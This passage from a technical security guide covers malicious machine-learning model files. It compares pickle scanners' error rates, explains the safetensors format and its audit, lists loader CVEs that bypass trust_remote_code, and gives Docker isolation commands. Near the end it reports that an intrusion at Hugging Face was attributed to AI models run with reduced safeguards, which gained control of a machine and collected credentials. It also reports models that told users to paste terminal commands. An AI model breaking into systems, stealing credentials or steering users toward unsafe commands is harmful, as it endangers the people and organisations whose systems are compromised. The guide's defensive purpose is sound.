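The researchers then collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025, and could load 77,974 of them. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. The researchers did not inspect the other 77,951 by hand, so the number of attacks it missed is unknown. They also tested only loading, so an attack that runs only at the first prediction would have gone unnoticed.

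The extra computing time is small. On a laptop, preparation took 0.1 to 2.3 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing added up to 3.2 seconds. Adding a framework, however, takes an experienced analyst one or two working days. Models may also require libraries that the test environment lacks, and the researchers had to exclude 12% of the files for this reason.

RE-MOAT has no defence against code that recognises the test environment and stays inactive. The researchers know of no public model that does this, but attackers have had little reason to try while few people use dynamic scanners. The method also looks only for effects on the computer, so it would miss a hidden rule that changes a prediction, or data stored in the weights that nothing extracts during the test. In June 2026 the researchers still planned to release their code only after peer review.

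### Static and dynamic tools on the same files

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, March 2026), written for SANS, a security training organisation, examines whether a company could use a static tool to screen models entering its internal collection. Nice ran `pickletools`, Fickling, ModelScan and picklescan on ordinary models and copies with injected code, in three common pickle-based formats. Static inspection could detect the injected code, but some tools flagged too many harmless models, and others missed malicious files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass-or-fail policy based on a single tool is brittle.

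Digregorio and colleagues provide error rates for a similar comparison. They used the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled to test PickleBall, with some changes to the labels:

| Tool | Method | Harmless files flagged (of 275) | Malicious files missed (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | 35 (12.7%) | 5 (8.5%) |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 117 (42.5%) | 0 |
| `weights_only` | Allowlist during loading | 117 (42.5%) | 0 |
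| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 73 (26.5%) | 0 |
| ModelTracer | Watches for known suspicious behaviour | 1 (0.4%) | 17 (28.8%) |
| RE-MOAT | Watches for anything outside normal behaviour | 0 | 0 |

The import allowlists blocked every malicious file but also many harmless ones. ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner, checks for a few system calls and commands, so it misses attacks that do damage in other ways, just as a denylist does.

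RE-MOAT's score is perfect partly because the researchers counted as harmless 21 files that the original collection had classed as malicious. Eighteen of them use Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, but only to print a message. With the original labels, RE-MOAT missed 21 of 80 malicious files (26%), while Fickling still missed none. Relabeling the files is reasonable for a tool that looks for damage to the computer, but a recipient should still refuse a file that uses `eval`, because ordinary weights don't need to run text as code.

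The zeros for Fickling and `weights_only` are weak evidence about new attacks, because the malicious files had been public long enough for developers to update their lists.

### How many models are malicious

Several studies have counted malicious models on Hugging Face:

- The three-month study that found 91, published in 2024, covered about 760,000 models according to *ShadowPickle*, which makes one in 8,400.
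- The developers of ModelTracer, also in 2024, found 14 among 12,793 models, or one in 900.
- RE-MOAT found 23 among 77,974 files from 2025, or one in 3,400.

The proportions differ partly because the studies selected files differently. All are minimum figures, since each study could count only what its own tool detected. Düzgün's scan of the whole hub looked only for attacks in GGUF files and found five malicious repositories.

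Protect AI began scanning the hub in October 2024, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. By April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. That is about one model with reported issues for every 27 repositories, over a hundred times the proportion that RE-MOAT found.

Most of the gap probably comes from what the scanners count. Protect AI counts each match with one of its rules as an issue, so a single model can have many issues. "Suspicious" usually means the file contains something an attacker could misuse, such as a Lambda layer, regardless of what the layer's code does. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog notes that code in model weights "is not always malicious".

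In March 2025, JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked as suspicious, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. Another marked model had a Lambda layer that started the Windows calculator. The calculator is harmless, but an attacker could use the same kind of layer to run any other command. Because both models get the same label, users may learn to ignore it.

JFrog also reported that over 96% of the models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false alarms. Many were flagged for `getattr`, which image models such as YOLO use to look up their own methods. JFrog sells a competing scanner and so benefits from a high figure, but simple arithmetic shows that the figure is plausible.

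### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company scans 100,000 model files, of which 30 are malicious. This is close to the proportion that RE-MOAT found. The scanner detects 90% of malicious files and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, a much lower rate of false alarms than ModelScan's in the comparison above. It then produces

30 × 0.90 = 27 correct alarms and

99,970 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

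Only 27 of 1,027 alarms, or 2.6%, are correct, even though the scanner classifies about 99% of all files correctly. Harmless files are so much more common than malicious ones that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the attacks do. For half of the alarms to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag no more than about one in 3,700 harmless files.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on where the files come from. Suppose the company instead scans 1,000 files that strangers sent by email, and 100 of them are malicious. The same scanner gives 90 correct alarms and 9 false ones, so 91% of its alarms are correct. An alarm about a file from an unknown sender therefore deserves more weight than the same alarm about a well-known publisher's model.

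In the first example, the scanner passes about 98,973 files, of which three are malicious. A clean result lowers the risk from one in 3,300 to one in 33,000. This calculation assumes the scanner detects every kind of attack equally well, which is too optimistic. Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are all open source, so attackers can test a file against them and change it until none of them flags it, and a clean result then provides no protection.

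### Using a verdict

The recipient should not load a file that any scanner has flagged, even if only one alarm in 38 is correct, as in the example with 100,000 files. Getting the same weights in safetensors format usually takes a few minutes, while recovering from a compromised computer can take far longer. If no other version exists, the recipient can look up the reason for the alarm and inspect that part of the file. If the alarm is "Suspicious: Lambda layer", for instance, the recipient should run the checks on Keras configurations and not load the file until they can explain what the code does.

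An incomplete scan also blocks the file. A scan is incomplete if it returns an error, shows no badge, is stuck in a queue, or gives a result such as "not a model" or "not a pickle" for a format the scanner was supposed to check. Hugging Face says scanning a new upload can take a few minutes, so it is worth waiting before treating a missing badge as a failure.

Recipients can run ModelScan on their own fixed copy:

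```
pip install modelscan
modelscan -p translator --show-skipped
```

The `--show-skipped` option lists files that ModelScan did not examine. These files need another scanner or a manual check, even if the summary shows no problems. For pickles, it is sensible to add Fickling because its allowlist can catch functions missing from ModelScan's denylist.

Even if a file passes every scanner, the recipient still has to make sure it passes the checks for its format and read any Python code that comes with it before loading it. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 respondents said that a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable about loading shared models. Some extra confidence is justified, because scanners catch careless and well-known attacks.

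## Converting to a weights-only format and loading in isolation

When a file fails inspection, the best replacement is usually the same weights in safetensors. The format has no way to store a pickle, an import or a path to another file. But if the publisher offers only a pickle, someone has to load it to make the safetensors copy. The safetensors file also doesn't include the program that uses the weights, so that has to be obtained separately.

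### A safetensors file byte by byte

A safetensors file has three parts: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the raw bytes of the tensors. Hugging Face specifies that the length has its lowest byte first and that the header starts with an opening brace. For the layer with two inputs and one output, the header is:

```
{"bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[0,4]},
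"weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,2],"data_offsets":[4,12]}}
```

Each entry gives the tensor's number type, its shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends, counted from the start of the data section, not the start of the file. `F32` means float32, so the bias takes four bytes and the two multipliers take eight. Without the line break, the header has 118 characters, and the library adds two spaces to reach a multiple of eight.

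| Bytes | Content |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | `78 00 00 00 00 00 00 00`, which is 120, the length of the header |
| 8 to 127 | The header and two spaces |
| 128 to 131 | The bias |
| 132 to 139 | The two multipliers |

The loader rejects the file unless it is exactly 8 + 120 + 12 = 140 bytes long and each tensor starts where the previous one ends. Each tensor's size must also match its shape. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the loader also rejects headers over 100 MB, which stops a malformed header from exhausting memory.

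The header can also have a `__metadata__` entry, which holds text. The safetensors library does not run this text, but other programs may misuse it.

### The audit and later flaws

The rule about the file's length comes from a one-week audit by two Trail of Bits consultants, described in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023). At the time, the loader accepted any amount of data after the last tensor. The auditors used this to make files that were valid in two formats at once, such as safetensors and Keras, so two programs could load different models from the same file.

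They reported ten problems, none of high severity, and Hugging Face resolved nine. The tenth was that the format allows tensors with no elements, which had to remain allowed because PyTorch produces them. The library's core, written in Rust, contained no code that bypasses the language's memory checks.

One of the resolved problems still matters to people who use other loaders. JSON doesn't specify what happens if a name appears twice. Hugging Face's loader rejected such a file, but other JSON parsers silently keep the first or last entry, so two programs could read different weights from the same file. Hugging Face responded by improving the documentation.

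EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* presents the result more confidently than the auditors did. They warn that a time-limited review cannot find every flaw. Still, the format is simple enough for a week of review to be meaningful.

Safetensors is now well established. It joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). But in March 2025, nearly half of the popular repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined still contained a pickle.

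The most serious later flaws were in programs that use safetensors files. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries that passed a model's configuration to Hydra, a tool for building Python objects from settings. Hydra can call any function named in the configuration, so the configuration could run code. Apple's FlexTok library read such settings from the `__metadata__` entry of a safetensors file. The other two were NVIDIA's NeMo, fixed in version 2.3.2, and Salesforce's Uni2TS, fixed in July 2025. Unit 42 found no attacks, but almost 50 libraries used by models on Hugging Face rely on Hydra in some way.

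### GGUF and its readers

GGUF doesn't store Python code either. Its main disadvantage is that the parser has to handle many types of metadata and quantized weights. llama.cpp's parser is in C and C++, where a missing check can corrupt memory.

In CVE-2024-21802, llama.cpp's file reader had space for four dimensions per tensor but did not check how many the file declared, so a tensor with more than four made it write past the end of that space. In CVE-2025-53630, the calculation of the tensors' total size could overflow, causing the reader to reserve too little memory. The developers fixed both flaws, but programs built on llama.cpp often include their own copy of the reader and need separate updates.

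More problems may emerge. The *ProtectAI / Huntr PoC Repository Index*, a bug hunter's list, includes reports about nested lists and overlapping tensors in GGUF, and about a crash when loading a safetensors file with NumPy. The titles do not show whether the developers confirmed these reports. For files from strangers, safetensors is safer than GGUF, and GGUF files should be loaded in an isolated environment.

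### Converting a pickle means loading it

A converter has to load a pickle before it can save the tensors, so any malicious code runs during the conversion. Dahlgren and colleagues found that Hugging Face's own conversion script called `torch.load` without `weights_only`. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, but these did not make the conversion itself safer. In December 2025, the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* described a conversion function in Transformers that ran text from a malicious checkpoint as Python code.

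The recipient should first check whether someone has already converted the model. Hugging Face has a tool that converts any public PyTorch model on request and offers the safetensors copy to the owner as a pull request (a proposed change to the repository). *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) collected 43,596 of these pull requests and found that most owners ignored them. An unmerged pull request may therefore contain a safetensors copy even if the main branch has only a pickle.

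A copy converted to a weights-only format still needs checking. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer demonstrated a way to compromise safetensors files with a malicious PyTorch model.

If there is no copy, the recipient can convert the file in a throwaway environment with this script, `convert.py`:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

state = torch.load("/in/model.pt", map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
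state = state.get("state_dict", state)
tensors = {name: t.contiguous().clone() for name, t in state.items()}
save_file(tensors, "/out/model.safetensors")
```

`clone` copies only the numbers that belong to each tensor and leaves out any surplus numbers that `torch.save` stored with them.

If `weights_only` blocks the file from loading, the recipient can turn it off, but only inside a virtual machine that they will delete afterwards. If the file stores a whole model, the script also needs the model's class and has to call `state_dict()` on the loaded object.

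After an unrestricted load, nothing inside the environment is trustworthy. The pickle's code could have replaced `save_file` or written a pickle under the name `model.safetensors`. The recipient should take out only that one file and check it elsewhere with a program that the pickle could not alter:

```python
import json, math, os, stat, struct, sys

WIDTH = {"BOOL": 1, "U8": 1, "I8": 1, "F8_E4M3": 1, "F8_E5M2": 1,
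         "U16": 2, "I16": 2, "F16": 2, "BF16": 2,
         "U32": 4, "I32": 4, "F32": 4, "U64": 8, "I64": 8, "F64": 8}

def need(ok, problem):
    if not ok:
        sys.exit("refuse: " + problem)

def unique(pairs):
    need(len(dict(pairs)) == len(pairs), "repeated name")
    return dict(pairs)

path = sys.argv[1]
status = os.lstat(path)  # does not follow links
need(stat.S_ISREG(status.st_mode), "not a regular file")
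with open(path, "rb") as f:
    length = struct.unpack("<Q", f.read(8))[0]
    need(length <= 100_000_000, "header too long")
    header = json.loads(f.read(length), object_pairs_hook=unique)

print("metadata:", header.pop("__metadata__", None))
end = 0
for name, t in sorted(header.items(), key=lambda x: x[1]["data_offsets"]):
    start, stop = t["data_offsets"]
    need(min(t["shape"], default=0) >= 0, "negative shape")
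    size = math.prod(t["shape"]) * WIDTH[t["dtype"]]
    need(start == end and stop - start == size, "gap or wrong size")
    print(t["dtype"], t["shape"], repr(name))
    end = stop
need(8 + length + end == status.st_size, "wrong file length")
```

The script also works for safetensors files downloaded directly from a hub, unless they use a rarer number type missing from `WIDTH`, such as 4-bit numbers. The user can add a missing type after looking up its size. As with the other inspection scripts, any error counts as a refusal.

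The next step is to compare the new file with the original. The recipient builds the architecture from trusted code and loads the tensors into it:

```python
from safetensors.torch import load_file
model.load_state_dict(load_file("model.safetensors"), strict=True)
```

With `strict=True`, PyTorch stops if a name is missing or unexpected. It stops if a shape differs even without this setting. The recipient then gives the same inputs to the original model inside the throwaway environment and to the converted model outside it. Both versions of the small layer should give 1.2247 for inputs of 1 and 2. This test is worthwhile because developers in the study by Casey and colleagues reported loading errors and worse performance after conversion.

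Matching outputs are evidence against accidental damage but not against sabotage, because a malicious pickle could change the weights and then use the changed weights to calculate the "original" answers. Results published by the model's developer are a better reference. Conversion rewrites the file, so the recipient should record the new hash.

### Code that comes with the repository

A safetensors file doesn't include the model's architecture, a text model's vocabulary, or the steps that prepare an image. For common models, `config.json` names an architecture that the Transformers library already includes. For others, the publisher may supply Python files, and an `auto_map` entry in `config.json` specifies which classes the library should load from them. These files are supposed to run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. When they run, they have all the user's permissions.

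Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems*, counted the repositories with such code on five hubs:

| Hub | With custom code | All repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,107,935 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 192,556 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 68,736 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
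| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The counts for the three large hubs include any model with a tag or a typical file name such as `modeling_*.py` or `__init__.py`, so some of these models may load without their code. Most models clearly don't need code of their own, and a recipient can often choose one of those.

The researchers then looked for weaknesses in the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. Bandit, a code checker, flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were `assert` statements, which pose little danger to a recipient. Semgrep, another code checker, flagged 4.6% of these repositories, mostly for unsafe deserialisation. Custom code can therefore load a pickle even if the main weights are in safetensors.

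Neither figure measures malicious code. ClamAV, picklescan, ModelScan and ModelAudit reported nothing in the code that runs during loading, but this is weak evidence because these scanners mainly examine model files.

The credential-stealing models of November 2026 used `auto_map` in this way. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of JFrog's report, *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, an AI agent built the first model and ran it on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, which leaked the agent's API key and database password. The code ran before Transformers read any weights. It collected environment variables, which often contain passwords, and the access token for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

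The code then uploaded this data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using a key stored in the code. A firewall that allows connections to Hugging Face for model downloads might not have stopped the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

### When trust_remote_code was off

In 2026, researchers disclosed several ways to run a repository's code without the user's permission.

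Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2026-4372. Transformers copied every field in `config.json` onto a Python object, including an internal field that selects which program runs part of the calculation. If that field named a second repository, Transformers downloaded and ran that repository's code. Version 5.3.0 fixed this in March 2026, but the CVE did not appear until 81 days later.

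INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists all earlier versions as affected, but Pluto Security, which found the flaw, narrows this to versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x with the optional `kernels` package installed. Users downloaded vulnerable versions about 232 million times during the exposure period, but `kernels` only about 1.7 million times, so the first number greatly overstates the exposure.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946* (2026) describes a simpler mistake in Transformers 5.2.0, CVE-2026-5241. When a user loaded a LightGlue model with `trust_remote_code=False`, the library loaded a nested component using the value of that setting in the model's `config.json` instead. The sender of the file could therefore turn on a setting that the user had turned off.

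Diffusers checked for custom code in one function and loaded it in another. In CVE-2026-44827, the two functions looked for different files. If the user had not requested a custom pipeline, the loading function turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a file name and looked for `None.py`, which the check ignored. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains how a repository could use this to run code and still return a working model.

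CVE-2026-44513 affected people who had followed the good advice to download the repository first. The check was part of the download function, so Diffusers skipped it when loading from a local folder. Version 0.38.0 fixed both flaws by moving the check to the point where the code loads.

Zaban and Shani also found that when users permit custom code, Transformers sometimes fetched the newest version of the Python file instead of the version that matched the configuration. It printed a warning but ran the code anyway. Anyone who needs a stranger's code should therefore read it, pin its version, and load it from a complete local copy without network access.

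These commands list the Python files in a downloaded repository and search its JSON files for the settings involved in these flaws:

```
find translator -name '*.py'
find translator -name '*.json' -exec python -m json.tool {} \; |
  grep -E 'auto_map|trust_remote_code|_attn_implementation_internal|_target_'
```

A direct search would miss letters written as numeric codes, so the JSON tool first converts them to plain text. Hydra uses the `_target_` key to name a class or function. A match needs an explanation, but a search with no matches doesn't rule out a new flaw.

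Running a script by hand also bypasses all these settings. In May 2026, HiddenLayer found a malicious repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a `loader.py` that downloaded a password-stealing program.

### Setting up an isolated load

NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* recommends running a model with as few permissions as possible, in isolation, and with limits on file size, time and resources. On Linux, Docker can apply most of these restrictions. Docker runs programs in containers, which here means separate environments on one computer and not file formats. This command converts a model with the script above:

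```
docker run --rm --network none --user 65534:65534 --read-only \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 16g --memory-swap 16g --pids-limit 256 \
  --ulimit fsize=20000000000 --tmpfs /tmp:size=1g \
  -v "$PWD/translator:/in:ro" -v "$PWD/out:/out" \
  model-tools timeout -s KILL 600 python /convert.py
```

`model-tools` is an environment that the recipient has prepared beforehand with Python, PyTorch, safetensors and `convert.py`. The user account in the container must be able to read the model's folder and write to `out`, which should be empty. The settings have the following effects:

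- `--network none` removes all network access. This would have prevented both the uploads in the November campaign and the download of a second repository in CVE-2026-4372.
- `--user` selects an account without special rights, and the two options on the next line prevent it from gaining any.
- `--read-only` and `:ro` protect the environment and the model from changes. Only `/out` and a small temporary folder are writable.
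- The memory, process, file-size and time limits stop a file that tries to exhaust the computer. They need adjusting for large models.

By default, Docker doesn't give a container the user's environment variables or home folder, so the model cannot read passwords stored there. Recipients should not share either with the container for convenience. They should also never give it access to Docker's control socket, because a program that can use the socket can start another container without these restrictions.

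Hugging Face's security incident in July 2026 shows why credentials matter. According to Zaban and Shani, the attacker first ran code on a single worker that processed datasets, then gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. If the machine had held no useful credentials, the attacker would have had much more trouble reaching other systems. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), a security chief calls network restrictions, separation and careful handling of credentials "the unglamorous ones" among the defences that matter.

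### Container, system-call filter or virtual machine

A container separates its files, users and network from the host's but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so code that exploits a kernel flaw can escape. Containers start quickly and are enough for inspecting files and for loading formats not meant to run code, such as safetensors and GGUF.

A system-call filter limits the requests that a program can make to the kernel, which exposes fewer kernel flaws. Docker applies a general filter by default. A stricter one is possible because loading a model needs few kinds of action, as the short allowlists in RE-MOAT show. However, Linux's standard filter, seccomp, cannot inspect file paths. It can stop a program from opening any files, but it cannot let the program open `model.pt` while blocking access to a private key, so it can supplement a container but not replace one.

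A virtual machine has its own kernel, so malicious code also has to break through the software that runs the machine. A virtual machine uses more memory than a container and takes longer to set up, particularly if the model needs a graphics processor. The extra work is justified for unrestricted pickles, TorchScript, SavedModels and a stranger's Python files, because an attacker can use them to run code without finding a new flaw. The virtual machine needs the same restrictions as the container, including no network and no shared home folder.

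| Danger | What isolation prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs during loading | Theft of credentials, contact with the attacker and changes to other files | The code can falsify the results |
| Code that runs at inference | The same, if inference also takes place in isolation | Full exposure if the user moves the model out after a test load |
| Reading or writing other files | Access to files outside the shared folders | Anything private that the user has put in those folders |
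| Memory corruption in the parser | The same as for malicious code; limits also stop exhaustion | An escape through a flaw in the kernel or the virtual machine software |
| Hidden data | Theft or damage elsewhere if a program extracts and runs the data inside | The data leaves with any copy of the file |

Isolation limits what a model can do to the computer but does not make its answers correct. The layer with the hidden trigger still returns 100 for an input of 7.25 when it runs in a virtual machine, and a bank that acts on the answer still approves the payment. A text model can also output instructions for the user to paste a command into a terminal, as the Mir2k models did. If an agent outside the isolated environment automatically runs the model's suggestions, the model can affect the computer without escaping, so the agent needs the same restrictions as the model.
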